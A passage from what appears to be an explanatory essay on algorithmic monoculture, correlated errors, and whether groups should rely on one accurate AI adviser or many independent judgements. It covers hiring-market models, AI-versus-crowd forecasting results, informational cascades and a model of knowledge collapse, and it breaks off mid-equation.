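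When the agents learned alone, the majority was right 87.39% of the time. When they could also copy the model of an agent they met at random, if that agent had earned more, the majority's accuracy fell to 84.83%, although individuals were about as accurate as before. Popular attributes had spread further merely because there were more agents to copy them from.

How the agents were rewarded mattered more. In another version, agents who were right split a fixed prize equally, so an agent earned most by being right when few others were. Group accuracy rose to 96.35% without copying and 95.44% with it. In a harder version with nine attributes of random importance, individuals were least accurate in the set-ups where groups were most accurate. These are simulations, and copying lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, but they show why an institution that rewards people only for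 their own accuracy can't expect them to maintain a useful diversity of methods.

### Two firms and one better ranking

The best-known argument for independence makes this conflict between individual and collective interest precise. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, as opposed to *polyculture*, in which they use different algorithms or their own judgement. The paper shows that monoculture can do harm even without an unforeseen shock, whereas the usual worry, borrowed from farming, is that one such shock may ruin the whole crop.

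In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own private method, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use a shared ranking that is more accurate. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, which divides a ranking's probability by a number φ for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. A higher φ therefore means a more accurate ranking. If φ is 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one, a private ranking puts A first 57% of the time and the shared one does so 60% of the time.

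If both firms use private rankings, the first to hire takes A with probability 12/21, B with probability 6/21 and C with probability 3/21, so its hire is worth 1.429 on average. The second firm's hire is worth an average of 0.667 if the first firm took A, 1.524 if it took B and 1.667 if it took C. The average of these three values, weighted by the probabilities above, is 1.054. Each firm is equally likely to hire first, so each expects (1.429 + 1.054)/2 = 1.241.

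If both use the shared ranking, the first firm does better, at 1.478. The second must take whoever is second on the same list, who is worth exactly 1 on average. Each firm now expects 1.239. The remaining two cases follow in the same way:

| A firm's expected hire | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

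A firm gains by switching to the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both switch and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. The same pattern appears in Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer. The first firm gains 0.049 from the better ranking, but the second loses 0.054 because its ranking is no longer independent of the first's. When the shared ranking wrongly puts candidate A last, both firms pass her over. She goes unhired 12.4% of the time with the shared ranking, against 11.6% with two private rankings.

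The two firms' hires have the highest total value, 2.509, when exactly one firm uses the shared ranking. The total is 2.483 when neither firm uses it and 2.478 when both do. The example therefore supports having one firm use the shared ranking, which is the better source, and the other not use it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, quite generally, two competing firms can both prefer a shared ranking of candidates even though both would do better if each used a private one. Suppose the shared ranking is only as accurate as a private one. A firm that hires second, after a rival that used the shared ranking, would then rather use its own. When the two rankings have different candidates at the top, the firm gets the first name on its own list instead of the second name on the shared one, and the proof assumes that the first name is better on average in such cases. As the shared ranking becomes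 more accurate, the firm eventually prefers it even when its rival uses it too, so at some level of accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent. At that level, sharing gives the firm exactly what its private ranking would give it against a rival with the more accurate shared ranking. This is less than it would get if neither firm shared, because the proof also assumes that a more accurate rival leaves worse candidates behind. If the shared ranking is very slightly more accurate than that, both firms strictly prefer it but are still worse off than if neither used it.

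The Mallows model always satisfies both assumptions, but other models don't. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard way to generate rankings, firms do equally well with a shared ranking or with independent rankings of the same accuracy. With 15 candidates and errors from the Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than the normal curve, a firm can even do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

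The losses can also be very small. In the example above, sharing costs the firms 0.2%, and the harm arises only if the shared ranking puts A first between roughly 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, the firms won't both use it. Above it, both gain compared with using private rankings, although up to about 64% their combined result would be better if only one of them used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4%, and show that the loss can be large relative to the total when some candidates would cost a firm more than they produce. In a related hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss and finds no sign of a grave risk to overall welfare. Firms may also use the shared ranking strategically instead of simply following it, which can improve welfare drastically according to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic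 Monoculture* (2025). The two-firm model proves that a better common source can make collective decisions worse, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect.

### Many firms

The effect can be much larger when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each applicant has a true value v, and every firm prefers applicants with higher v. A firm sees only v + X, where X is random noise. Under monoculture, all firms see the same X for a given applicant, while under polyculture each firm draws its own. The applicants have preferences among the firms, and there are fewer jobs than applicants.

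Peng and Garg assume that the market settles into a *stable matching*, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. In their model this works as if all firms set the same bar. Each firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimate clears the bar, and each applicant accepts the offer she likes best. An applicant gets a job under monoculture if her single estimate clears the bar, and under polyculture if her highest estimate does, since she needs only one offer.

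Judging people by their highest evaluation can work well when the evaluations are independent. Suppose Alice is worth 0.6 and Bob 0.5, and each estimate of their worth includes noise that is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. If each is estimated once, Bob scores higher than Alice about 40% of the time. If 25 firms estimate each of them independently, Bob's highest estimate beats Alice's only about 3% of the time. Over 25 estimates, nearly everybody gets a noise term close to 0.5 at least once, so the person with the higher true value usually gets the higher top estimate.

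As the number of firms grows, the chance of getting a job approaches 1 for every applicant good enough to deserve one of the available places and 0 for everyone else. The firms never exchange any information. Under monoculture the same share of mistakes remains however many firms there are. This holds even if the shared algorithm is far more accurate than any one firm's own judgement, which makes it the strongest theoretical result in favour of independence. (As with averaging, though, any error that the firms share remains.)

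The result requires the highest of many noise draws to settle close to a predictable value. This happens when the noise is *light-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rarer than under an exponential distribution. Uniform and normal noise are examples. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) proves the reverse for *long-tailed* noise, such as the Pareto distribution, where enormous errors are uncommon but not negligible. A noise variable X is long-tailed if, for any fixed amount d, the chance that X exceeds x + d, given that it exceeds x, approaches 1 as x grows.

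With many firms, the bar becomes very high. Under long-tailed noise, an applicant needs great luck to clear it, and one who is better by d is hardly more likely to do so. In the limit, everyone has the same chance of a job whatever their true value, so hiring by many independent evaluators becomes a lottery. One shared evaluator with the same noise would still favour better applicants somewhat. In simulations with 2,000 students and 1,000 college places, adding colleges made admission depend more on true value under uniform noise and less under Pareto noise, with little change under exponential noise, which lies between the two.

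Which case applies to real employers is an empirical question. Independence should help if firms misjudge applicants by moderate amounts, but if a forged CV occasionally fools a firm completely, the best-rated applicants may be the best forgers. This danger comes from relying on the highest estimate. Peng and Garg point out that averaging many independent estimates would separate better from worse applicants whenever the noise has a finite mean, which includes many long-tailed cases. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, accept the informational argument for polyculture when the evaluators are equally good, but reply that one algorithm could combine them all, which is an argument for a common adviser.

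Applicants may see this differently from firms. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets their first choice, because all firms share the same estimate of each applicant. Under polyculture, more people end up at a firm lower on their list. Polyculture also rewards people for sending more applications, since each one is another chance at a good estimate. Applications cost money, and students who sent 15 or more through the Common App, a shared American college application system, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

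### Shut out everywhere

Another objection to monoculture is that it can lead every firm to reject the same person. The writer Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Kyle Behm, who applied for many jobs without success. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of his mental health condition. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman turned this into a general argument in 2022. As Hedden and Raghavan summarise it, a rejection by one firm matters much less if the next firm uses a different algorithm, but if all firms use the same one, the applicant may be out of work altogether.

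Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the result *outcome homogenization* and measure it by dividing the joint failure rate by the rate expected if failures were independent. For the two reviewers at the start of this argument, the ratio is 1 at ρ = 0 and 5.5 at ρ = 0.5. In tests on three datasets, training models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects, depending on the adaptation method.

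Toups and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial systems that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold between 2020 and 2022. They compared three systems on each of three tasks, using eleven test datasets in all. The table shows results for three of those datasets. Its figures for independent errors are the product of the three systems' error rates.

| Task and dataset | Error rate of the best system | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
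|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Recognising facial emotion (FER+) | 15.6% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Judging the sentiment of a text (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Often, about half of the best system's errors were ones that no competitor could have corrected. Upgrades did little to reduce these shared errors. When one system improved, errors that both others also made were 27% of those it could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's 2021 system fixed 78 shared errors on WAIMAI and introduced 78 new ones.

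These are errors on test data, and the study can't show whether they arose because the systems shared components or because the items were hard. They are also not hiring decisions. (Kim and colleagues have simulated résumé screening, which comes up below with the evidence on today's models.)

Peng and Garg reply to this objection in the case of hiring. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Hedden and Raghavan develop the point. Under monoculture, a candidate whom one firm rejects may well be the next firm's top choice, because the people ranked above her have already taken jobs. Polyculture can also leave a candidate without a job, even if she comes second on every list.

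Hedden and Raghavan check this by counting cases with three candidates and two firms. If the firms share one ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate gets no job in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible combinations, and she gets no job in 12. So if we know nothing about the algorithms, her risk is one third either way.

Monoculture and polyculture may leave the same number of applicants without jobs, but not necessarily the same applicants. With light-tailed noise, monoculture is more likely to exclude applicants whom firms would have hired had they known the applicants' true value. Whether it is also more likely to exclude a whole social group depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks one group or another at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a whole group, while under polyculture some members of each group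 may still get jobs. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture can't exclude an entire group, but polyculture still might by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from a single ranking. There is some evidence that shared failures affect some groups more than others. In the dermatology comparison by Toups and colleagues, the two AI models failed together on the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no such difference.

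The reply also works only where the number of places is fixed. A bank can lend to everyone it considers creditworthy, and a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't prevent one for another. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of sound borrowers. If their errors are independent, all three refuse fewer than 1% of sound borrowers, but if they use the same model, all three refuse 20%. Monoculture therefore shuts more people out in this case, including more of those whom lenders ought to refuse. If each lender wrongly accepts 20% of unsound borrowers, 49% of them find a willing lender when errors are independent, against 20% under a shared model.

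## The case for one accurate common adviser

When three lenders share a model, they are right or wrong together, so their customers' outcomes depend on how accurate the model is. If it is accurate enough, sharing it is better than relying on three separate judgements, or even thousands. How accurate it has to be depends mainly on how strongly people's own errors correlate.

### The break-even condition

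However many people join an unbiased crowd, the expected squared error of its mean can't fall below ρσ², which is the crowd's floor. An adviser therefore beats even an unlimited crowd if

adviser's expected squared error < ρσ²

Suppose each person's errors have a variance of 400, a typical miss of 20, and the adviser's expected squared error is 25, a typical miss of 5. The adviser is then more accurate than a crowd of any size once ρ is above 25/400, or 0.0625. The effective number of judges gives the same threshold, because it takes 16 independent people to match this adviser, and a crowd with correlated errors is never more accurate than 1/ρ independent people, which is 16 at ρ = 0.0625.

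If the crowd also shares a bias b, its floor rises to b² + ρσ². A crowd of any size that is 5 too high on average can't beat this adviser, even if its members' errors are otherwise independent. The adviser's bias needs no separate term because the adviser's expected squared error already includes it.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove a similar limit for yes-or-no questions. They had AI models in mind, but the mathematics applies to any voters. On each question, every voter has a hidden score made up of a shared part and a private part, both normally distributed, and she answers wrongly if her score falls below a fixed line. Any two voters' scores have correlation ρ. In an unlimited crowd the private parts cancel, so the majority is wrong whenever the shared part is low enough to push more than half the voters below the line.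 If each voter is wrong with probability ε, below one half, this happens with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. No other way of combining the votes does better.

If each voter is right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.2, the unlimited crowd is still wrong 12% of the time, so an adviser who is right more than 88% of the time beats it. At ρ = 0.1 the adviser would have to be right about 95% of the time, and at ρ = 0.3 about 83%. (This ρ describes the hidden scores. The correlation between the right-or-wrong answers themselves is lower.)

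### What suits each person and what suits the group

A person who consults the adviser doesn't have to copy it. If she gives its answer a weight w and her own estimate the remaining 1−w, and the two errors are unrelated, her expected squared error is

25w² + 400(1−w)²

Her expected squared error is smallest when w is 400/425, or 94%, which reduces it from 400 to about 23.5. She therefore has good reason to give the adviser this much weight, and so does everybody else. But if they all do, the group's mean contains 94% of the adviser's error, however large the group is. The table shows the results for 1,000 people, first if their own errors are independent and then if they correlate at 0.2.

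| Weight on the adviser | Each person's expected squared error | Error of the mean, ρ = 0 | Error of the mean, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 0.40 | 80.3 |
| 1.6% (best for the group if ρ = 0) | 387.5 | 0.39 | 77.8 |
| 76% (best for the group if ρ = 0.2) | 37.1 | 14.6 | 19.1 |
| 94% (best for each person) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 22.4 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If each person relies on the adviser as much as is sensible for them individually, the group's squared error becomes more than 50 times as large when errors are independent, but falls from 80 to 22 when errors have a correlation of 0.2. In the second case, people still rely on the adviser more than is ideal for the group, but this adds little error compared with the amount they remove by consulting it at all.

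For a large crowd and an adviser with expected squared error a², this private behaviour helps the group when ρ is above a²/(σ² + 2a²), which is about 0.056 here. If the adviser is only as accurate as the people consulting it, the threshold is one third. The less accurate the adviser, the more correlated the crowd's errors must already be for it to help.

No individual has a reason to rely less on the adviser for the group's sake. If one of the 1,000 people returns to her own estimate, her expected squared error becomes 17 times as large, while the expected squared error of the group's mean falls by about 0.2%. An institution can avoid this problem by collecting people's own estimates before they see the adviser's answer. It can then combine those estimates with the adviser's answer, giving the answer whatever weight suits the group, and each person can still give it 94% weight in her own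 decisions.

The error of the mean doesn't always matter, either. If 1,000 farmers each work out how much fertiliser to use on their own fields, nobody averages their answers. The sum of their individual errors matters instead, so an adviser that cuts each farmer's expected squared error by 94% is good for them as a group, unless many simultaneous mistakes do more harm than the same mistakes made separately. The conflict between private and collective interest arises when a vote, a market price or a panel combines the judgements.

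The table also assumes that the adviser's errors are unrelated to people's errors. An AI model that learned from human writing may well share some human mistakes, in which case the crowd's estimates add less to the adviser's. In the case with ρ = 0.2, once the adviser's error and the error of the crowd's mean correlate at about 0.56, the best weight on the crowd is zero. Shared errors don't change the break-even condition, which compares the adviser alone with the crowd alone.

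### How correlated are people's errors?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, says the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, citing a 2014 study by Albert Mannes and others. Spiro uses this range as a yardstick for AI models but doesn't measure it independently, so it is a rough guide at best. If the range is right, the average of even a very large crowd is only about as accurate as the average of 3 to 10 independent people. An adviser would beat such a crowd if its typical miss were less than about a third of one person's at ρ = 0.1, or a little over half at ρ = 0.3. The adviser in the example, with a quarter of one person's typical miss, beats the crowd across the whole range.

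Some correlation between errors is likely almost everywhere, because people learn from the same books, read the same news and share many prejudices. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. The two dermatologists whom Toups and colleagues compared with AI systems also erred together more often than chance would predict.

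However, errors can also be highly correlated because outcomes depend partly on chance, particularly in forecasting. Suppose two people give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. If we count heads as 1 and tails as 0, their errors are always both −0.5 or both +0.5. The correlation is 1, yet neither person has made a mistake that an adviser could correct. Measured correlations between forecasters' errors include some of this shared effect of chance. The break-even condition still holds, but no adviser can remove the error that comes from chance, so a high floor for the crowd's error doesn't mean that a better adviser is possible.

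### One algorithm built from many

Hedden and Raghavan argue for a common source in hiring. They deny that the extra information from independent algorithms is a general objection to monoculture, partly because firms can usually choose which tools to use and partly because a single algorithm can combine many others.

The worst results for monoculture in Peng and Garg's large market come from a model in which every firm must use the shared ranking. A firm that is free to choose can gain by looking for good candidates whom the shared ranking overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan cite a bound for markets where firms choose between shared and independent rankings of varying quality. The best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as the one the firms end up with, and the gap can be much smaller outside pathological cases.

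A guarantee of at least half the possible value is not very reassuring by itself. The tiny losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's two-firm model are better grounds for optimism. The bound also depends on firms choosing rationally, so it does not apply where a head office or ministry imposes one tool on everybody, or where buyers misjudge how accurate the tools are.

The argument about combining algorithms is stronger. One central algorithm could do as well as Peng and Garg's independent firms by collecting every firm's estimate of each candidate and using the highest. It could do better by averaging the estimates, since the mean is the best way to combine them when the noise is normally distributed.

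Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose true values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three systems:

- ordinary monoculture, in which all firms share one noisy estimate of each candidate
- polyculture, in which each firm has its own
- ensemble monoculture, in which all firms share the mean of the estimates that the polyculture firms would have had

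In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs, candidates had random preferences among the firms, and a standard procedure found a stable matching. Hedden and Raghavan scored each system by the average true value of the people hired, on a scale from 0 for hiring the worst possible candidates to 1 for hiring the best. Over 1,000 runs, the ensemble scored highest in every comparison, with polyculture slightly lower and ordinary monoculture lower still.

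The size of the gap depends on how much noise the design assumes. If the estimates correlate with true value at r, hiring the candidates with the highest estimates scores about (1 + r)/2 on this scale, and hiring at random scores 0.5. A single noisy estimate has an r of 0.89, so ordinary monoculture scores about 0.95 however many firms there are. The mean of ten estimates has an r of 0.99 and scores about 0.99. Even one shared estimate does well here because there is only half as much noise as real variation between candidates. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2, ordinary monoculture would score about 0.72 and an ensemble of ten about 0.92.

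These results support pooling independent information, but not replacing ten independent judgements with one model that is no better than any of them, since polyculture beat that arrangement every time. They also assume that the firms' estimates are independent. If the firms' errors correlate, averaging can reduce the ensemble's error only to a certain point, as with any other average.

### What pooling costs

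Building such an ensemble may not be worth the money. In an example from Hedden and Raghavan, one algorithm uses a personality test and another collects information from candidates' social media. Each source may add too little to the other for a central developer to pay for both. If the diversity comes from human hiring managers, somebody would have to ask every manager about the candidates, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

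Hedden and Raghavan reply that competition rewards a firm for bringing in new information. This seems right, but a firm does that by adding its own judgement to the shared one. Their reply therefore depends on firms not all following the common adviser.

Another drawback appears only over time. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may lower its estimate of her and stop showing her to anyone, so nobody discovers that the estimate was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan consider this loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

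Hedden and Raghavan use a simple model in which people arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that nobody knows, and each person picks the one with the better record so far. Under monoculture everybody sees the whole record, while under polyculture people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's record, plus a few initial trials common to all. At the end, they pool all the results and check whether the option with the higher probability of success has the better record.

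The better option can have an unlucky run early on, after which people stop choosing it and its record can't recover. When groups keep separate records, bad luck in one group doesn't put off the others, and their experience can reveal the mistake. In simulations of 1,000 choices, monoculture failed to identify the better option more often than polyculture did, and having more groups reduced the failures. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that polyculture identifies the better option more often whatever the two success rates are, if the process continues long enough.

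Hiring forces some exploration, because two firms can't employ the same person and most must go further down the list. In a second model, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture still produced better hires than ordinary monoculture and left fewer candidates whose worth an outside observer would misjudge. An ensemble that started with all the firms' information made much better hires than either, and left about as few misjudged candidates as polyculture. In every case, the model generously assumes that all firms see how well every other firm's employees perform.

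An adviser can also explore deliberately. Some algorithms give uncertain options a bonus so that people try them more often, and the large online platforms already show users some results that look slightly worse than the best. Users who ignore recommendations or have unusual tastes also explore. But each user generally wants the option that looks best now. As Hedden and Raghavan remark, nobody wants to buy a probably inferior car to gather information for later customers. The danger therefore seems greatest where people follow one adviser closely and one person's choice doesn't limit another's, as when thousands of doctors can all prescribe the same drug.

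### The best model against a vote of models

Tests of AI models provide direct evidence on whether to follow one good source or combine several. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

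Somebody who doesn't know which model is best would do well to take a majority vote, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote was roughly ten percentage points more accurate than the average model, which scored about 75%, and only four of the 15 models beat it. Shared errors did make the vote much less accurate, since 15 models with the same accuracies and independent errors would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

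A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent. Suppose one voter is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and two others are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right only 86.8% of the time. The two weaker voters wrongly outvote the best one with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 and correctly outvote her with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. Because they are wrong more often than right when they outvote her, the most accurate rule is to follow her every time.

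This probably explains much of Chen's findings in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026). Chen formed all 455 possible sets of three from 15 current models and compared each set's majority vote with its best member. On a hard set of questions, the vote was ten percentage points worse on average. On easier questions, where the models were closer to one another, it was two points worse.

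Diversity does seem to help a little when models are similarly accurate. When Chen used such models, three answers from different models beat three answers from repeated runs of the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 1 to 5 points over 60 random splits of the questions. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant.

A more ambitious approach is to predict which model is most likely to answer each question correctly. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more often than 1−β, where β is the joint failure rate. On Chen's hard questions this ceiling was 97% and the best single model scored 85%, a gap of 12 points. On the easier questions the gap was 4.4 points, and Chen tested four automatic methods of choosing a model on them. The most successful closed about 9% of the gap, which could be luck.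 Another of the four was a language model given a summary of every model's strengths, and it chose the best single model for every question. So even when another model has the right answer, it can be very hard to tell that it should be trusted over the best one.

Turkmen and colleagues have the best counter-example. They chose up to 12 models for yes-or-no medical questions, adding at each step the model that contributed the most new information. Instead of taking a simple vote, they used a much more refined method, learning how to interpret each pattern of responses from questions with known answers. Sets of five chosen this way were wrong on 16.3% of new questions, against 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model was wrong about 16.9% of the time in one of the runs, so the advantage over it is small, and the comparison is inexact because the figures for the sets are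 averages over several runs. Using all 12 models increased the error again, partly because 12 yes-or-no answers can form 4,096 patterns and most were too rare to learn from.

In all these tests, the researchers could use questions with known answers to learn which models were best. Choosing the best common adviser is much harder when nobody can score the candidates, as with new legal questions or distant forecasts, and a vote then looks more attractive.

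### AI against human crowds

Forecasting offers the cleanest comparison with people because we eventually learn who was right. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The break-even condition applies directly because the Brier score is a squared error.

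Spiro compared three AI models with the community forecast on Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' predictions into a median, with more weight on recent ones. Over 568 questions, the community forecast had a mean squared error of 0.084. The best model, a version of Claude Sonnet, had an error of 0.161, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both had errors of about 0.18. Because the models might have learned some outcomes in training, Spiro also repeated the comparison without 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The community's error was then 0.100 and the best model's was 0.212. On this evidence, people who replaced the community forecast with any of these models would have roughly doubled their expected squared error.

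But these are old models, and the test gave them only each question's title and background, while human forecasters could follow the news. Systems designed for forecasting have since improved quickly. When Metaculus (2026) announced its FutureEval benchmark in February 2026, it reported that people were still ahead, but projected that AI could overtake its community by April 2026 and its selected professional forecasters by mid-2027.

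In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its own regularly renewed set of questions. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), this means the two were statistically indistinguishable, so either could still be modestly better. If the finding holds up, AI caught up with very good forecasters about a year earlier than Metaculus projected, although the two benchmarks use different questions and different people.

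On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants forecast matters such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether American states or EU countries would restrict the building of data centres. The Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that other AIs finished second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

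One win among hundreds of entrants may be partly luck, but three of the top five places are harder to attribute to luck. However, the entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens such tournament results to exhibition matches. Winning the Cup also doesn't show that an adviser meets the break-even condition. The Cup ranks individual entrants, while the condition requires the adviser to beat the crowd's combined forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the individuals in it.

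The contests are also becoming less of a comparison between one model and many independent people. Some of the best AI forecasters combine models from different companies, which investigate separate parts of a question and debate the answer. These systems are closer to Hedden and Raghavan's ensemble than to a single model. Many human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of their errors may come from the same models.

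There would be a strong practical case for a common adviser even if it only matched the best people. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from top human forecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For most decisions, the realistic alternative to a cheap common adviser is one person's guess, which is much easier to beat than a well-run crowd.

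The evidence is thinner for the questions that governments and companies often care about most, including conditional ones such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. Forecasts several years ahead are even harder to assess, because the Metaculus Cup covers only four months and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for their longer-range predictions to be checked.

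## The case that deference to AI runs down shared knowledge

The comparisons so far are about how best to combine people's knowledge with an adviser's answer, and they treat that knowledge as fixed. But people learn partly because they need answers, and others benefit from what they learn. Someone who solves a problem herself may explain it to a colleague or write it up for strangers. If she gets the answer from an AI model, she may do neither. Economists call this kind of effect on other people's knowledge an *information externality* when a person doesn't take it into account in deciding how hard to think or learn.

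### Herds

Two papers from 1992 showed how a group can waste information even when everyone in it reasons correctly. They are Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In the simplest version, people choose one after another between two options, only one of which is right. Each person has a private clue, or signal, and sees what earlier people chose but not why.

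Suppose the signals are independent and right 70% of the time, and anyone who finds the evidence tied follows her own signal. The first person follows her signal. The second person also follows his, because it either agrees with her choice or leaves the evidence tied, so his choice reveals his signal. If the first two choices agree, the third person should join them whatever her own signal is, because two signals outweigh one. Her choice then reveals nothing about her signal, so everyone after her faces the same situation she did, and the result is called an *informational cascade*.

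If the first two choices disagree, they cancel out and the third person starts afresh. Each pair of people therefore starts a correct cascade with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and a wrong one with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. In nearly 99% of sequences, a cascade has begun by the tenth person. If 101 people revealed their signals instead, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Even a million people choosing in sequence would settle on the right answer only 84.5% of the time, about as often as a majority vote of five independent people.

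Each person in a cascade is acting reasonably. When the third person's signal contradicts the first two choices, those choices are still right 70% of the time. If she followed her own signal, later people would learn something from her choice, but she would be wrong more often.

An adviser can start a cascade immediately. Suppose everyone first sees the same recommendation from an AI model that is right 75% of the time. Anyone whose signal disagrees should follow the AI, so even the first person's choice reveals nothing about their signal, and everybody is right 75% of the time. Without the AI, the first two people are right 70% of the time, the third 78.4%, and later people approach 84.5%. The AI therefore makes the first two people more accurate but everyone after them less accurate. It would have to be right at least 84.5% of the time to avoid harming people late in the sequence.

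Cascades are fragile, though, because they rest on very little evidence. One public test of the two options may end a cascade, and cascades don't start if people share their evidence as well as their choices.

### Knowledge as a by-product

In the herding models, people get their signals without effort, and the only problem is that the group fails to share them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, studies what happens when getting evidence takes effort and AI makes that effort less worthwhile.

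In their model, each person tries to be right about both a general fact that matters to everyone and a fact about her own situation. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work and what is wrong with her patient. The two kinds of knowledge are *complements*, meaning each is worth more to someone who also has the other. In the base model, knowledge of one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge.

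Effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. She benefits from the first but hardly at all from the second, because her contribution is a tiny part of the total. The AI supplies only the first kind, through recommendations about each user's own situation. In this model, its errors for different users are unrelated, so the harm doesn't come from shared mistakes.

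Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of a person's error. A precision of 4, for example, means a typical miss of half a unit. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, which everyone shares. The precision of a person's knowledge about her own situation is

Y = 1/σ² + λe + τ

where 1/σ² is what she knows at the start, λe is what she learns by making effort e, and τ is the precision of the AI's recommendation. A prediction succeeds if it falls within one unit of the truth. With normally distributed errors of precision x, this happens with probability G(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1. If v is the value of getting only the general fact right and w is the extra value of getting both right, her expected payoff is

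v·G(X) + w·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

The last term is the cost of effort, with α above 1. She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

e^(α−1) = w·λ·G(X)·g(Y)

where g is the slope of G. If there is more general knowledge, G(X) is larger and she makes more effort. If the AI is more accurate, Y is larger, the slope g(Y) is smaller and she makes less.

General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

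1/X(next) = 1/(X + κe) + Σ²

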